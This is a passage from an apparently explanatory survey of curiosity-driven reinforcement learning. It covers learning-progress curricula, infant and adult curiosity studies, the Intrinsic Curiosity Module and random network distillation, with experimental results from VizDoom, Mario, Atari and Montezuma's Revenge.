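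The playground was also easy in that everything came to rest after each action, so interesting situations were always one action away. Ngo, Luciw and colleagues (2013), in *Confidence-based progress-driven self-generated goals for skill acquisition in developmental robots*, built a robot arm that could plan further ahead. The arm placed coloured blocks and predicted whether each would stay where it was put. It tried placements whose outcomes were still statistically uncertain. If it could already predict the outcome of every placement within reach, it set itself the goal of creating an arrangement that allowed an uncertain placement, and planned the moves to get there. It learned to stack several blocks as a by-product, because some uncertain placements are only possible on top of a stack.

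### From regions to goals

If a robot always drops a block, it can predict the failure perfectly. Its prediction error is then zero, so practising earns it no reward for prediction progress, even though it still has to learn to place the block. Researchers therefore began to measure progress in competence, the agent's probability of achieving a goal. If the robot's success rate at placing a block rises from 20 to 50 per cent, its competence progress is 0.3.

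Ideally, an agent would practise the goal on which it is about to improve most. It cannot observe future improvement, so most methods use recent improvement as a substitute. Many also take the absolute value:

absolute progress(g) = |C_now(g) − C_earlier(g)|

where C(g) is the estimated competence on goal g. A drop from 0.9 to 0.6 then counts as much as a rise from 0.6 to 0.9, so the agent returns to skills it is losing. As a reward for the controller, this would be perverse, since the agent could earn it by forgetting. Here the number only decides what to practise next, while the controller still receives its reward for achieving the goal.

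Taking the absolute value makes measurement noise a bigger problem. *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* (Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of collecting jungle wood in Minecraft. If the agent starts in a jungle only 20 per cent of the time, its success rate can never exceed 20 per cent. A rule that favours goals of middling difficulty might select this goal forever. A rule that rewards progress avoids this in principle, because the true success rate stays constant. But if the agent compares its success rates over two sets of 20 attempts, they will differ by about 0.1 on average through chance alone, and the absolute value counts that difference as progress.

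Longer intervals reduce this noise but delay the estimate. Kanitscheider and colleagues show that an intermediate interval gives the smallest error. In practice, they subtract a slow-moving average of the success rate from a fast-moving one.

### Curricula that follow progress

Matiisen, Oliver and colleagues (2017), in *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning*, applied the same measure to teaching. A teacher program chose training tasks for a student program according to the slope of the student's learning curve on each task. In the first test, the student learned to add numbers of up to nine digits. When the length of both numbers increased together, the versions that used the absolute value of the slope beat the best hand-made curriculum. When the teacher chose the two lengths separately, the hand-made curriculum was hard to beat, and even picking tasks uniformly at random was competitive.

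The second test was a Minecraft maze of four rooms separated by walls and lava. A student that trained only on this maze made no progress. When the student could first practise on four simpler mazes, the automatic teacher worked about as well as a hand-made sequence. The teacher needed no schedule for when to move on, but people still had to supply the simpler mazes.

Kanitscheider and colleagues used a much larger set of tasks, in which an agent had to obtain any of 107 Minecraft items on request. Many items can be obtained only after others. If an agent can learn only one of N tasks at a given moment and samples tasks uniformly, it spends 1/N of its practice on that task. Their best agent learned to obtain each of 82 items in more than 5 per cent of attempts, compared with 17 items for uniform sampling.

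The progress curriculum explains only part of the best agent's performance. That agent also received a bonus for obtaining items it could not yet get reliably, whatever item it had been asked for. Uniform sampling with this bonus did better than uniform sampling alone, but worse than the curriculum and bonus together. When the curriculum counted only increases in success, the agent repeatedly forgot and rediscovered a large share of its items, which supports measuring progress as the absolute change in success. Each result comes from a single run, because a run took 21 days on 32 graphics processors.

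### MAGELLAN

Tracking progress on each goal separately becomes impractical when there are many goals. With 25,000 goals and 500,000 practice episodes, uniform sampling gives each goal 20 attempts, too few to measure a small change. Testing every goal once after each 1,000 practice episodes would take 25 test episodes for every practice episode. Designers can group similar goals and measure progress by group, as IAC does by region, but this requires knowing which goals belong together.

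Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, instead trained a language model to estimate its own competence. The agent is a small language model that acts in a text-based world. A second copy of the model, trained on the agent's recent successes and failures, estimates the probability that the agent will achieve a given goal. Because the copy represents similar goals similarly, one attempt at growing a plant also updates its estimates for other plant-growing goals. The algorithm measures progress on a goal as the absolute difference between the current estimate and one from an older version of the estimator. It chooses at least a fifth of goals at random and samples the rest in proportion to this progress.

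Gaven and colleagues tested MAGELLAN in Little-Zoo, a world where the agent picks up objects and uses them to grow plants and animals. Of the 25,000 goals, 80 per cent were impossible because a necessary object was missing, and only about 25 involved growing a carnivore. An agent that sampled goals uniformly would attempt these goals about 500 times during training. Averaged over eight runs, MAGELLAN was the only method to reach at least 90 per cent success in every category without goal groups made by experts.

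A method that used goal groups made by experts learned even faster than MAGELLAN. The experts had put all the impossible goals into one group, so the agent could dismiss them together, while MAGELLAN had to work out which goals were impossible. On goals it had never practised, MAGELLAN's estimates were off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.09 for the expert groups and 0.53 for a method that tracked each goal separately. MAGELLAN's error was larger for carnivores, at 0.30.

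Little-Zoo suited the method because similar goals in it do require similar skills. It was also deterministic and fully visible to the agent, so the experiment provides little evidence about goals whose success depends on chance.

### Learnable but worthless tasks

Learning progress measures whether an agent can learn something, but not whether it is worth learning. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) imagine an agent that keeps arranging silverware in slightly different ways. Each arrangement is new and learnable, so it yields some progress. The supply of such tasks is endless, so the agent may never try anything else.

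The researchers demonstrated the problem in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. They combined 15 tasks they considered interesting with 90 boring variations, such as collecting anywhere from two to ten pieces of wood, and 1,023 tasks at which the agent always failed. A language model, GPT-3, received a list of what the agent could already do and judged which tasks a person would find interesting to learn next. The algorithm multiplied the sampling weight of the tasks judged uninteresting by 0.001.

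If all 105 learnable tasks showed equal progress, this filter would raise the share of practice the agent spends on the interesting ones from 14 per cent to over 99 per cent. The table gives the median results of ten runs. A task counted as learned if the agent succeeded at it at least 20 per cent of the time.

| How the agent chose tasks | Learnable tasks learned (of 105) | Interesting tasks learned (of 15) | Average success on learnable tasks |
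|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly at random | 4 | 3 | 3% |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 | 42% |
| By progress and interest | 82 | 14 | 56% |

Ignoring the boring tasks even helped the agent learn more of them, presumably because skills from the other tasks carried over. In BabyAI, a grid world with 1,364 tasks, the three methods learned only 1, 4 and 8 tasks. The filter accounted for the increase from 4 to 8, but average success stayed below 1 per cent for every method.

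The judgement was fairly easy in the Crafter test because the boring tasks were obvious repetitions. The filter also helped when Zhang and colleagues tried combinations of tasks and different names for the same task. But they decided in advance which tasks were interesting, so the results show that a language model can reproduce their judgement but leave open whether that judgement is right. A task that looks dull to people could still be the first step towards something valuable.

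In a later version, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), a language model invents the tasks itself. As a second check, the model compares each new task with the most similar ones in an archive and rejects it if it isn't interestingly different. Both systems depart from the original idea of artificial curiosity, since part of the signal now comes from human writing instead of the agent's own learning. But the objection they respond to is sound, because a measure of progress gives the same score to the hundredth arrangement of forks and the first step in cooking if the agent improves equally fast at both.

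### Tests on infants and adults

Oudeyer and colleagues offered their robot as a "tool for thoughts" about child development rather than a model of it, and they did not expect learning progress to be a child's only motive. The idea can still be tested in people. If it holds, they should stay with an activity while they are improving and leave it when they stop improving.

In an influential 2012 study, Celeste Kidd, Steven Piantadosi and Richard Aslin showed several dozen infants aged seven and eight months sequences of simple visual events. They used a statistical model to calculate how surprising each event was, given the ones before it. The infants were most likely to look away when an event was either very predictable or very surprising.

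This fits Berlyne's preference for intermediate novelty, but it isn't a direct test of learning progress. Suppose an observer has seen one event nine times and another once, and estimates their probabilities from these counts. Seeing the rare event again changes the estimates by 0.044 bits, while seeing the common one again changes them by 0.0007 bits. An infant who sought information gain should therefore have watched the surprising events longest. To explain why the infants looked away, we also have to assume that very surprising events seemed unlearnable to them or were too hard to process.

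Francesco Poli and colleagues addressed part of this problem in 2020 by separating learning progress from surprise, which the 2012 study did not do. They showed eight-month-olds sequences that differed in how predictable a target's location was, and used a model of an ideal learner to calculate surprise and learning progress for each event. The infants tended to keep watching while the model was still learning and to look away when its progress fell. But the calculated progress was the model's, and a real infant may learn more slowly. The model's progress also shrinks as a sequence goes on and the infant gets tired, so the conclusion depends on separating the two effects statistically. And the infants could only watch or look away, whereas a curious robot chooses among activities.

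In 2021, Alexandr Ten and colleagues had nearly 400 adults play a computer game with four guessing activities. Three had rules of increasing difficulty that the players could discover, and the answers in the fourth were random. After trying each activity, the players chose freely among them for many trials. The statistical models that best fitted their choices used both the players' recent scores and their learning progress.

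The random activity makes this a stronger test than the infant studies. Scores are low both in a hard activity that a player has just begun and in a random one, so a player who sought low scores would find both equally attractive. The two differ in progress, because only the score in the hard activity rises with practice. Gaven and colleagues describe this study and similar ones as confirming that people monitor their own progress, which is somewhat too strong because the players' choices determined how much they practised each activity, and therefore how much progress they made. Someone who liked an activity for another reason would practise it more and improve at it, and the data would show progress and preference together. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to control the scores, for instance by giving two activities the same current score when only one had been rising.

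## Error in learned features: the Intrinsic Curiosity Module

A robot with a few sensors can measure its learning progress region by region. By the mid-2010s, many agents learned directly from images, which makes measuring progress this way much harder. In 2017, Pathak and colleagues gave their agents four successive frames of 42 by 42 pixels, or 7,056 numbers per observation. Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity splits its space along one dimension at a time, and splitting on the brightness of one pixel rarely separates different kinds of situations.

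Pathak and colleagues considered rewarding learning progress but set the idea aside because they knew of no computationally feasible way to measure it. That was somewhat too strong, since Graves and colleagues measured progress in deep networks the same year, although they used it to choose tasks from a list and not to explore a world seen through a camera. Still, prediction error takes much less computation. The agent makes one prediction and one comparison per step, and it doesn't have to keep an old model, a full history or a set of regions.

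Going back to prediction error also brought back the noisy-TV problem. Pathak and colleagues tried to solve it by having the model predict features, which are numbers that a network computes from an image. They wanted features that omit whatever is irrelevant to the agent. Stadie, Levine and Abbeel had already measured error in a feature space in 2015, using an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. But an autoencoder has to retain anything that covers many pixels, including leaves moving in a breeze.

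### An encoder and two models

The Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) computes the reward from the observation s before an action a and the observation s′ after it:

1. The encoder φ turns each observation into a list of 288 features, φ(s) and φ(s′).
2. The inverse model receives both lists and guesses which action the agent took.
3. The forward model receives φ(s) and the action, and predicts φ(s′).
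4. The agent receives a reward proportional to the forward model's squared error.

The forward model is a world model that works in feature space. The inverse model is there to train the encoder. When the agent has a fixed set of actions, the inverse loss is the surprisal of the action it took:

L_I = −log P(a | φ(s), φ(s′))

The forward loss and the reward are

L_F = ½ ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

r_int = η L_F

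where φ̂(s′) is the prediction, the bars stand for the length of the difference, and η scales the reward. Pathak and colleagues combine everything in one objective, which training minimises:

−λ E[Σ r] + (1 − β) L_I + β L_F

Here r is the sum of extrinsic and intrinsic reward, and λ = 0.1 weighs the controller's learning against the two losses. This β, set to 0.2, balances those losses and is unrelated to the weight on intrinsic reward. The objective has the same conflict as Schmidhuber's 1990 proposal, because r includes the forward error that the last term is meant to reduce. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2026) uses the same loss weights, 0.8 and 0.2, for its own version of the module.

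The inverse loss also prevents a trivial solution. If the encoder gave every image the same features, the forward model would predict them perfectly and the reward would fall to zero. But the inverse model could then do no better than chance at predicting the action. With four equally frequent actions, its loss would be log 4 = 1.39, which contributes 0.8 × 1.39 = 1.11 to the objective. Suppose a more informative encoder lets the inverse model give the correct action a probability of 0.9, but raises the forward loss to 0.5. The objective is then 0.8 × 0.11 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.18, so training favours the informative encoder.

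### What the inverse task leaves out

According to Pathak and colleagues, good features should represent only what the agent controls and what can affect it, such as a vehicle that someone else is driving.

Suppose an agent steps left or right in front of a tree on a windy day. The trunk shifts in the opposite direction in the image, so the inverse model can recognise the step from the trunk alone. The positions of the leaves don't improve its guess, so training doesn't teach the encoder to represent them. The forward model soon learns to predict the trunk's shift without error. If the features contain nothing about the leaves, the agent no longer earns reward by watching them.

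However, the inverse loss neither rewards nor penalises the encoder for including the leaves. The encoder's random initial weights let some information about them through, and keeping it doesn't raise the inverse loss. Only the forward loss penalises keeping it, and that loss is weighted less than the inverse loss.

An encoder trained on the inverse task can also leave out too much. An approaching vehicle doesn't reveal which way the agent has just stepped, so the encoder may ignore it even though it could soon hit the agent. Burda and colleagues noted in 2018 that inverse features may miss important things the agent cannot immediately affect. They may also miss delayed effects. If a switch turns on a lamp ten steps later, the images just before and just after the press differ only in the switch, so the encoder can learn to recognise the press without representing the lamp.

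### Noise the agent can trigger

If the agent carries the remote control from Savinov and colleagues' example, a change of picture on the television is excellent evidence that it pressed the button. The encoder must give different pictures different features to detect the change, and the forward model then has to predict which picture will come next. Suppose there are eight equally likely pictures and the encoder uses one feature per picture, setting the matching feature to 1 and the others to 0. The best prediction is 1/8 for every feature. Its squared distance from the result is (7/8)² + 7 × (1/8)² = 0.875, so with η = 1 every press yields a reward of 0.44, however long the model trains.

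Hou and colleagues measured how much this matters in Mountain Car, a simulation of an underpowered car in a valley. They divided the combinations of position and speed into 100 bins and counted how many the agent visited. An agent rewarded for error in inverse features visited 91 per cent. When they added a control that froze the car and replaced the observation with random numbers, the same method reached only 13 per cent, the largest drop among the seven methods they compared.

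The noise doesn't have to be random. Blad and colleagues tested ICM in a chain of rooms with closed doors, where the agent sees only a small area in front of it. When the agent turns, it sees things that were not in its previous observation, so the forward model cannot predict them. Turning is also among the easiest actions to recognise from two successive images, so the encoder tends to keep the layout that makes it recognisable. ICM helped in chains of three and four rooms, but with six rooms the agent spent the great majority of its steps turning and did hardly better than an agent without curiosity.

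### The search for a vest in VizDoom

Pathak and colleagues first tested ICM in VizDoom, a research version of the shooting game *Doom*. The agent could move forward, left or right, or do nothing. It had up to 2,100 steps to find a vest in a map of nine rooms, and received a reward of +1 for finding it and zero otherwise. They varied the difficulty by changing where the agent started and labelled the settings "dense", "sparse" and "very sparse", although the only reward in every setting was for finding the vest.

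All agents in this comparison used the learning algorithm A3C, which trains a controller on several copies of the game at once. One agent had no curiosity reward. Another had a reward for error in predicting pixels, computed by a module similar to ICM but without the inverse model.

| Setting | Start | No curiosity | Pixel error | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Any of 17 places | Learned slowly | Learned, but less well than ICM | Learned fastest |
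| Sparse | 270 steps from the vest | Failed | Succeeded about as quickly as ICM | Succeeded |
| Very sparse | 350 steps from the vest | Never succeeded | Never succeeded | Perfect score in 66% of runs |

Pathak and colleagues ran each method three times, so 66 per cent presumably means two runs out of three. The module's advantage over no curiosity is clear, but its advantage over pixel error in the hardest setting is based on very few runs. In the sparse setting, pixel error did just as well. They explained that an agent with a fixed starting point sees the same wall textures at the start of every attempt, which makes pixels easier to predict.

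*Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* tested robustness by replacing 40 per cent of every image with white noise in the sparse setting. ICM still achieved a perfect score, while the pixel-error agent, which had solved the task without the noise, struggled. This shows that the encoder can ignore noise unrelated to the agent's actions. But the noise covered the same part of the image wherever the agent went, so there was no particular place for the agent to get stuck. The experiment therefore didn't test the usual noisy-TV trap, and it didn't include noise that the agent could switch on.

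Pathak and colleagues also compared ICM with VIME, a method that rewards information gain. The scores below are for the sparse setting.

| Method | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| A3C alone | 0% | 0% |
| A3C with ICM | 100% | 100% |
| TRPO alone | 26.0% | 0% |
| TRPO with VIME | 46.1% | 27.1% |

TRPO is a different learning algorithm, and its figures came from another group's paper, so the comparison mixes the effect of the reward with the effects of the algorithm and the settings. In a simpler and more informative control, Pathak and colleagues replaced the curiosity reward with random numbers from several distributions. No agent reached the vest, so the benefit did not come merely from having a varying reward.

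Agents trained on curiosity alone, with no reward for the vest, learned to walk along corridors and sometimes crossed the whole map. An agent that first explored a different map this way then learned the very sparse task faster than one that started from scratch. The second map in this test also had new textures, and the pixel-error agent failed completely.

### Super Mario without a score

Pathak and colleagues trained an agent on *Super Mario Bros.* with no extrinsic reward. It learned to get through more than 30 per cent of the first level and to dodge and kill enemies. Its progress stopped at a pit 38 per cent of the way through, which Mario can cross only with a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses. An agent that gets most of the sequence right still falls in and dies without observing what lies beyond the pit, so it earns no curiosity reward for nearly crossing.

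They then tested whether what the agent had learned carried over to later levels. The figures are the average distances it covered. On the first level, the average was 711.

| Training | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 only | 32 | 319 |
| Level 1, then 1.5 million iterations on the new level | 466 | 98 |
| New level only, 1.5 million iterations | 400 | 12 |
| New level only, 3.5 million (Level 2) or 5 million (Level 3) iterations | 456 | 42 |

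Level 3 looks similar to Level 1, and the agent did fairly well there without further training. Level 2 takes place at night, and the agent made almost no progress until it had trained there. Pathak and colleagues concluded that starting with Level 1 was better than training only on Level 2, even for longer. The average distances, 466 and 456, are too close to support this, since each has a standard error of more than 30. Better evidence is that the agent with earlier training got past a distance of 600 in 43 per cent of cases, compared with 28 per cent for the agent trained only on Level 2.

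On Level 3, more training made the agent worse. It soon reached an obstacle it couldn't pass, and its model already predicted everything before that point. With almost no curiosity reward left, its policy gradually deteriorated. A fading reward for familiar places is useful when the agent can move on to new ones, but here it was stuck, and the remaining reward was too small to maintain the skills it had learned.

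### Fifty-four environments and four kinds of features

In 2018, Burda, Pathak and colleagues tested error-based curiosity on a much larger scale. They used 48 Atari games, *Super Mario Bros.*, a two-player version of Pong, two simulated robot tasks and two versions of a three-dimensional maze. Outside the mazes and a few side experiments, the agents learned from curiosity alone, and the researchers used the game score only to measure what the agents had learned.

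Burda and colleagues argued that the features a curious agent predicts should be compact, so that the model can learn to predict them. They should also be sufficient, meaning that they retain everything important, and stable, meaning that they don't change during training. While an encoder is still learning, the reward drifts even when the agent's knowledge hasn't changed. For example, if training halves every feature, the squared error falls to a quarter.

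"Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning" compared four things for the agent to predict: the pixels themselves, random features, inverse features as in ICM, and the features of a variational autoencoder (VAE). Random features come from a network with fixed random weights. A VAE is a type of autoencoder that represents each image as a probability distribution over a few features.

| Features | Stable | Compact | Sufficient | Result without extrinsic reward |
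|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | Yes | No | Yes | Poor in every environment tested |
| VAE | No | Yes | Yes | No better than random or inverse features, and somewhat unstable |
| Random | Yes | Maybe | Maybe | Higher score than random play in 70% of Atari games |
| Inverse | No | Yes | Maybe | Higher score than random play in 75% of Atari games |

Random features did surprisingly well. An untrained network still gives different images different features, and in games with simple graphics this seems to preserve enough information. Random features also don't change during training, so the forward model has a fixed target. Inverse features beat random ones in 55 per cent of the Atari games, or about 26 of 48. If the two were equally likely to win each game, inverse features would do at least this well about one time in three.

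This result complicates the explanation that Pathak and colleagues gave for ICM's success. A random encoder doesn't learn to ignore what the agent cannot control, yet it worked nearly as well. In most of these games, predicting something simpler than pixels apparently mattered more than filtering out irrelevant details. Learned features did have an advantage in *Super Mario Bros.* when agents moved to a level with different colours. Training on the first level then helped only agents that used inverse features, whereas it helped with either kind of feature when the colours were similar. Burda and colleagues treated this as preliminary because it involved only two pairs of levels.

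Random play is a weak baseline, but in some games the curious agents scored about as well as agents trained on the score itself. Burda and colleagues suggested that novelty and score go together because game designers arrange levels so that players keep meeting new things as they progress. In *Breakout*, for example, hitting bricks earns points and also leaves a less familiar pattern of bricks. Novelty does not always raise the score, however. Curious agents did worse than random play in some games, including *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*. In *Pong*, an agent learned to prolong the rallies without winning more points. When curiosity controlled both paddles, the rallies became so long that the game's emulator broke down and began cycling through random colours.

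More training also helped in *Super Mario Bros.*, where Burda and colleagues trained the agent about a hundred times longer than in the 2017 experiments and used a more stable learning algorithm. With 2,048 copies of the game running in parallel, the agent discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. The earlier agent had therefore failed to cross the pit because of the controller's learning algorithm, as Pathak and colleagues had suspected, and not because of a limit in this kind of reward.

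### Why the agents avoided dying

The curious agents learned to stay alive even though they received no reward for surviving and no penalty for dying. Burda and colleagues first had to rule out a simple explanation. Learning algorithms usually receive a signal when a game ends and count no rewards after it, so any positive reward per step gives the agent a reason to survive. In *Breakout*, a constant reward of +1 for each step alive is enough to produce a high score without curiosity.

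They therefore removed the signal. The agent's return continued across deaths, so dying only sent it back to the start of the game. It had seen the start many times and could predict what would happen there, so it earned little reward until it got back to less familiar parts.

Suppose an agent at the edge of what it knows receives a reward of 0.2 per step, and dying sends it back to a stretch of 50 steps that yield 0.01 each. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, staying alive at the edge is worth 0.2/(1 − 0.99) = 20. If the agent dies, the familiar stretch is worth 0.4, and the return to the edge 50 steps later is worth 0.605 × 20 = 12.1. Dying therefore lowers the agent's expected discounted reward by about 7.5, even though the designer set no penalty for death.

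This kind of caution depends on the start of the game being boring. If the start contained an endless source of surprise, the same agent would have a reason to die repeatedly. The 2017 Mario experiment is harder to interpret because that agent received no further reward after it died, which may partly explain its skill at dodging enemies.

### The maze with a television

Burda and colleagues built a maze of nine rooms to test curiosity combined with a task reward. The agent started in the room farthest from the goal and received +1 for reaching it. Without curiosity, it did not find the goal in any trial. With a curiosity reward, it typically learned to reach the goal every time, whether the reward used inverse or random features.

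They then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically with both kinds of features. The inverse task requires the encoder to represent the channel because the agent's action changes it, and a random encoder isn't trained to discard anything. So the robustness to white noise that Pathak and colleagues had reported did not extend to noise the agent could trigger.

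In long runs, the agents sometimes learned to reach the goal consistently despite the television. This may be because the task reward outweighed the reward from the television once they had found the goal.

The scores from 2017 and 2018 are now mainly of historical interest, but researchers still use ICM as a baseline. In *ARM-FM* (2025), ICM was the strongest of three curiosity methods on grid-world tasks with keys and doors. Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, found that it was competitive on some tasks without added noise but almost never succeeded in grid worlds where the agent's actions triggered noise.

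## Error on a fixed random target: random network distillation

The television in the maze slowed both kinds of agents because their forward models had to predict which channel would come next. In their October 2018 paper, Burda and colleagues replaced this task with a deterministic one: the model receives an observation and predicts a second, fixed network's output for the same observation. They called the method random network distillation (RND).

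### A frozen network and its imitator

The target network f starts with random weights and keeps them. The predictor network f̂ learns to reproduce the target's output. Each step goes as follows:

1. The agent acts and receives a new observation s′.
2. The target turns s′ into a list of features, f(s′).
3. The predictor computes its own list, f̂(s′), from the same observation.
4. The agent receives the reward r_int = ‖f̂(s′) − f(s′)‖².
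5. Training adjusts the predictor to reduce this error on the observations the agent has collected.

Suppose the agent carries a remote control that makes a television show one of eight pictures at random. Unlike a forward model, the RND predictor receives the picture after it has appeared, so it has only eight outputs to learn. If the error for each picture starts at 1 and halves whenever that picture appears, the total reward is at most 2 per picture, or 16 for all eight, however often the agent presses the button.

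The method needs a predictor that does well on familiar images and badly on new ones. Burda and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits. They trained a predictor on zeros mixed with one other digit, then measured its error on unseen images of that second digit. The error fell as the second digit's share of the training images grew. In this test, ordinary training did not produce a predictor that matched the target even on images unlike those it had trained on. Such a predictor would ruin the method, because new observations would earn no reward.

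### Novelty instead of ignorance

The RND reward depends only on the new observation, not on the previous observation or the action. It therefore measures how unfamiliar an observation is rather than how well the agent can predict the effects of its actions. Suppose a room has a lamp and a fan, each with its own switch, and the agent has often seen every combination of on and off. If someone then swaps the wires, a forward model would mispredict what each switch does, so an agent rewarded for prediction error would have a reason to investigate. An RND agent would receive almost no reward, because every resulting image is familiar.

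Conversely, an agent may be able to predict exactly how a wall will look once it has painted it red, and still earn an RND reward because the sight is unfamiliar. The reward works like a bonus based on visit counts, such as 1/√n for the nth visit to a state. Counting fails with camera images because most of them occur only once, whereas training the predictor on one image also reduces its error on similar ones.

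The table applies the four causes of prediction error from the same paper to both methods.

| Cause of error | Forward model | RND |
|---|---|---|
| Too little data | Yes | Yes |
| Random outcomes | Yes | No, because the target computes a fixed function |
| Missing information or capacity | Yes | No, if the predictor can represent the target |
| Training that misses the best model | Yes | Yes |

Giving both networks the same design ensures that the predictor can represent the target, but poor optimisation can still leave an error on familiar images. An autoencoder's target is also fully determined by its input, since it is the image itself, but the autoencoder may lack the capacity to reproduce every detail. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game, an agent rewarded for reconstruction error did better than one without a bonus but worse than one using RND.

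### Scales, discounts and game over

A frozen target cannot adapt to the scale of its inputs. If a dark game's pixel values vary a tenth as much as usual, the features of a linear target also vary a tenth as much, and squared differences shrink by a factor of 100. Burda and colleagues therefore subtract a running mean from each pixel, divide by its running standard deviation and clip the result to between −5 and 5. They also divide the reward by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the intrinsic return, so that the same weight on curiosity can work across games.

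The agent estimates the extrinsic and the intrinsic return separately and adds the estimates:

V = V_ext + V_int

This allows a different discount factor, γ, for each reward. With γ = 0.99, a reward 500 steps away counts for 0.7 per cent of its value, while with γ = 0.999 it counts for 61 per cent. Raising the extrinsic factor to 0.999 greatly improved the scores in *Montezuma's Revenge*, but raising the intrinsic factor as well made them worse.

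Separate estimates also let the intrinsic return continue after the game ends. Suppose a difficult jump succeeds one time in ten and leads to a secret room worth 5 in curiosity reward, while staying put is worth 1. If a failed jump ends all future reward, jumping is worth 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. If the agent starts again after failing, and a fresh start is worth 0.9, jumping is worth 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.31. The extrinsic return still has to stop at game over, because otherwise the agent could collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat.

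In experiments, agents whose intrinsic return continued across games found more rooms than agents whose intrinsic return stopped at game over, but average scores were similar when task reward was included. When the intrinsic and task returns both stopped at game over, estimating them separately did no better than using one combined estimate.

### Montezuma's Revenge

The first level of *Montezuma's Revenge* has 24 rooms with keys, locked doors and deadly obstacles, and rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. Burda and colleagues trained their agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used learning algorithm, for 1.97 billion frames, about a year of continuous play. They compared RND with PPO alone and with an otherwise identical agent that had to predict the random features of the next observation. The table gives average final scores on six games with rare rewards.

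| Game | PPO alone | Forward-model error | RND | Best earlier method | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Gravitar* | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 2,209 | 3,351 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 3,700 | 4,753 |
| *Pitfall!* | 0 | 0 | −3 | 0 | 6,464 |
| *Private Eye* | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 15,806 | 69,571 |
| *Solaris* | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,380 | 12,327 |
| *Venture* | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,813 | 1,188 |

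*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* describes RND as the first known method to beat the average human in *Montezuma's Revenge* without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. Even with no task reward, RND agents consistently found more than half of the rooms. In an experiment with 1,024 copies of the game running in parallel, the average score reached 10,070. One run in a smaller experiment visited all 24 rooms and completed the level once.

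The forward-model agent scored less than PPO alone because the game's randomness had unintentionally created a noisy TV. To prevent agents from memorising a sequence of moves, the researchers had the game repeat the previous action with probability 0.25, so an agent about to cross into another room couldn't predict which room it would see next. As with the coin, some squared error remained however long the model trained. This error was large because the two rooms looked so different, so the agent kept moving back and forth across the boundary. RND did not have this problem because its predictor receives the new room as input.

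RND rarely completed the level. The last room is behind two locked doors, and the level has six doors but only four keys, each of which works once. The agent therefore has to leave two easier doors shut, although opening them would earn an immediate reward. The novelty of the final room was too far in the future to outweigh the lost reward. Burda and colleagues concluded that RND can handle local choices, such as whether to touch an object, but not plans this long.

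### Playing near dangerous objects

Once the agent had collected all the rewards it could reliably get, it often began playing with things that could kill it. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, it jumped back and forth over a moving skull, stepped between laser gates and got on and off disappearing bridges. It did something similar in *Pitfall!*.

Burda and colleagues suggested that such situations are hard to reach, so the agent rarely experiences them and the predictor's error on them stays large. Moving objects probably add to the error. If the agent and the skull can each be in 50 positions, the predictor has to learn 2,500 combinations, compared with 50 without the skull. The reward has no term for danger. The agent also had less to lose by dying than an ordinary game player, because its intrinsic return continued in the next game.

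### A screen that never repeats

The eight pictures on the television soon become familiar, but white noise practically never repeats, because a screen of 200 black or white pixels can show 2²⁰⁰ different images. The target gives each image a definite output, but the predictor hasn't trained on that image. The error therefore comes from too little data, which is the only cause of error that RND is supposed to reward.

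How long this occupies the agent depends on how well the predictor generalises. If the target were linear, about 200 suitable images would determine all of its weights, and the predictor would then be right about every later image. A deep network computes a far more complicated function, so the error can remain large for a very long time. The uncertainty is still epistemic, but it is about an arbitrary function of the pixels, and the agent learns nothing useful about its surroundings by reducing it.

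The reward in random network distillation (RND) can disappear too early. Pecháč, Chovanec and Farkaš (2023), in *Self-supervised network distillation*, report that RND needs a well-chosen initial target, that its reward fades as the predictor adapts, and that it barely detects small changes in an image. An important event, such as picking up a key, may change only a few pixels.

They therefore train the target as well. In one version, training pushes the features of different frames apart and pulls the features of altered copies of the same frame together. This makes the predictor's task harder and the reward last longer. Across ten environments, agents trained this way generally earned more task reward than the baselines in the same training time. Pecháč and colleagues believed they were the first to complete the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge* with intrinsic motivation, overlooking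 the RND run that had already done so. Because the target moves, however, the error can rise when nothing new has happened. On a white-noise screen, pushing different frames apart should also make the trap worse.

### Comparing bonuses across Atari

The RND paper combined a new reward with a great deal of training and several other techniques. Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues tried to isolate the reward's effect in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (2021). They added each bonus to the same agent, Rainbow, which combines several improvements to neural-network Q-learning, and trained it for 200 million frames per game. The baseline was ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent usually takes the action it rates highest but sometimes acts at random.

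In *Montezuma's Revenge*, RND and the older pseudo-counts clearly helped, each averaging close to 5,000 points. Pseudo-counts use a model of image probabilities to estimate how often the agent has seen something similar. ICM barely beat the baseline. On six other games with rare rewards, no bonus was visibly better than ε-greedy, which won by a clear margin in *Gravitar*. Across 60 games, the bonuses helped in a few and did about as much harm in others.

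Ali Taïga and colleagues checked whether the bonus settings or the length of training could explain this result. Choosing the settings on five other games instead of *Montezuma's Revenge* made little difference. Training for a billion frames didn't help on the games with rare rewards either, except that RND continued to improve in *Montezuma's Revenge*. They concluded that much of the apparent progress in exploration may have come from better learning algorithms and from testing mainly on one game.

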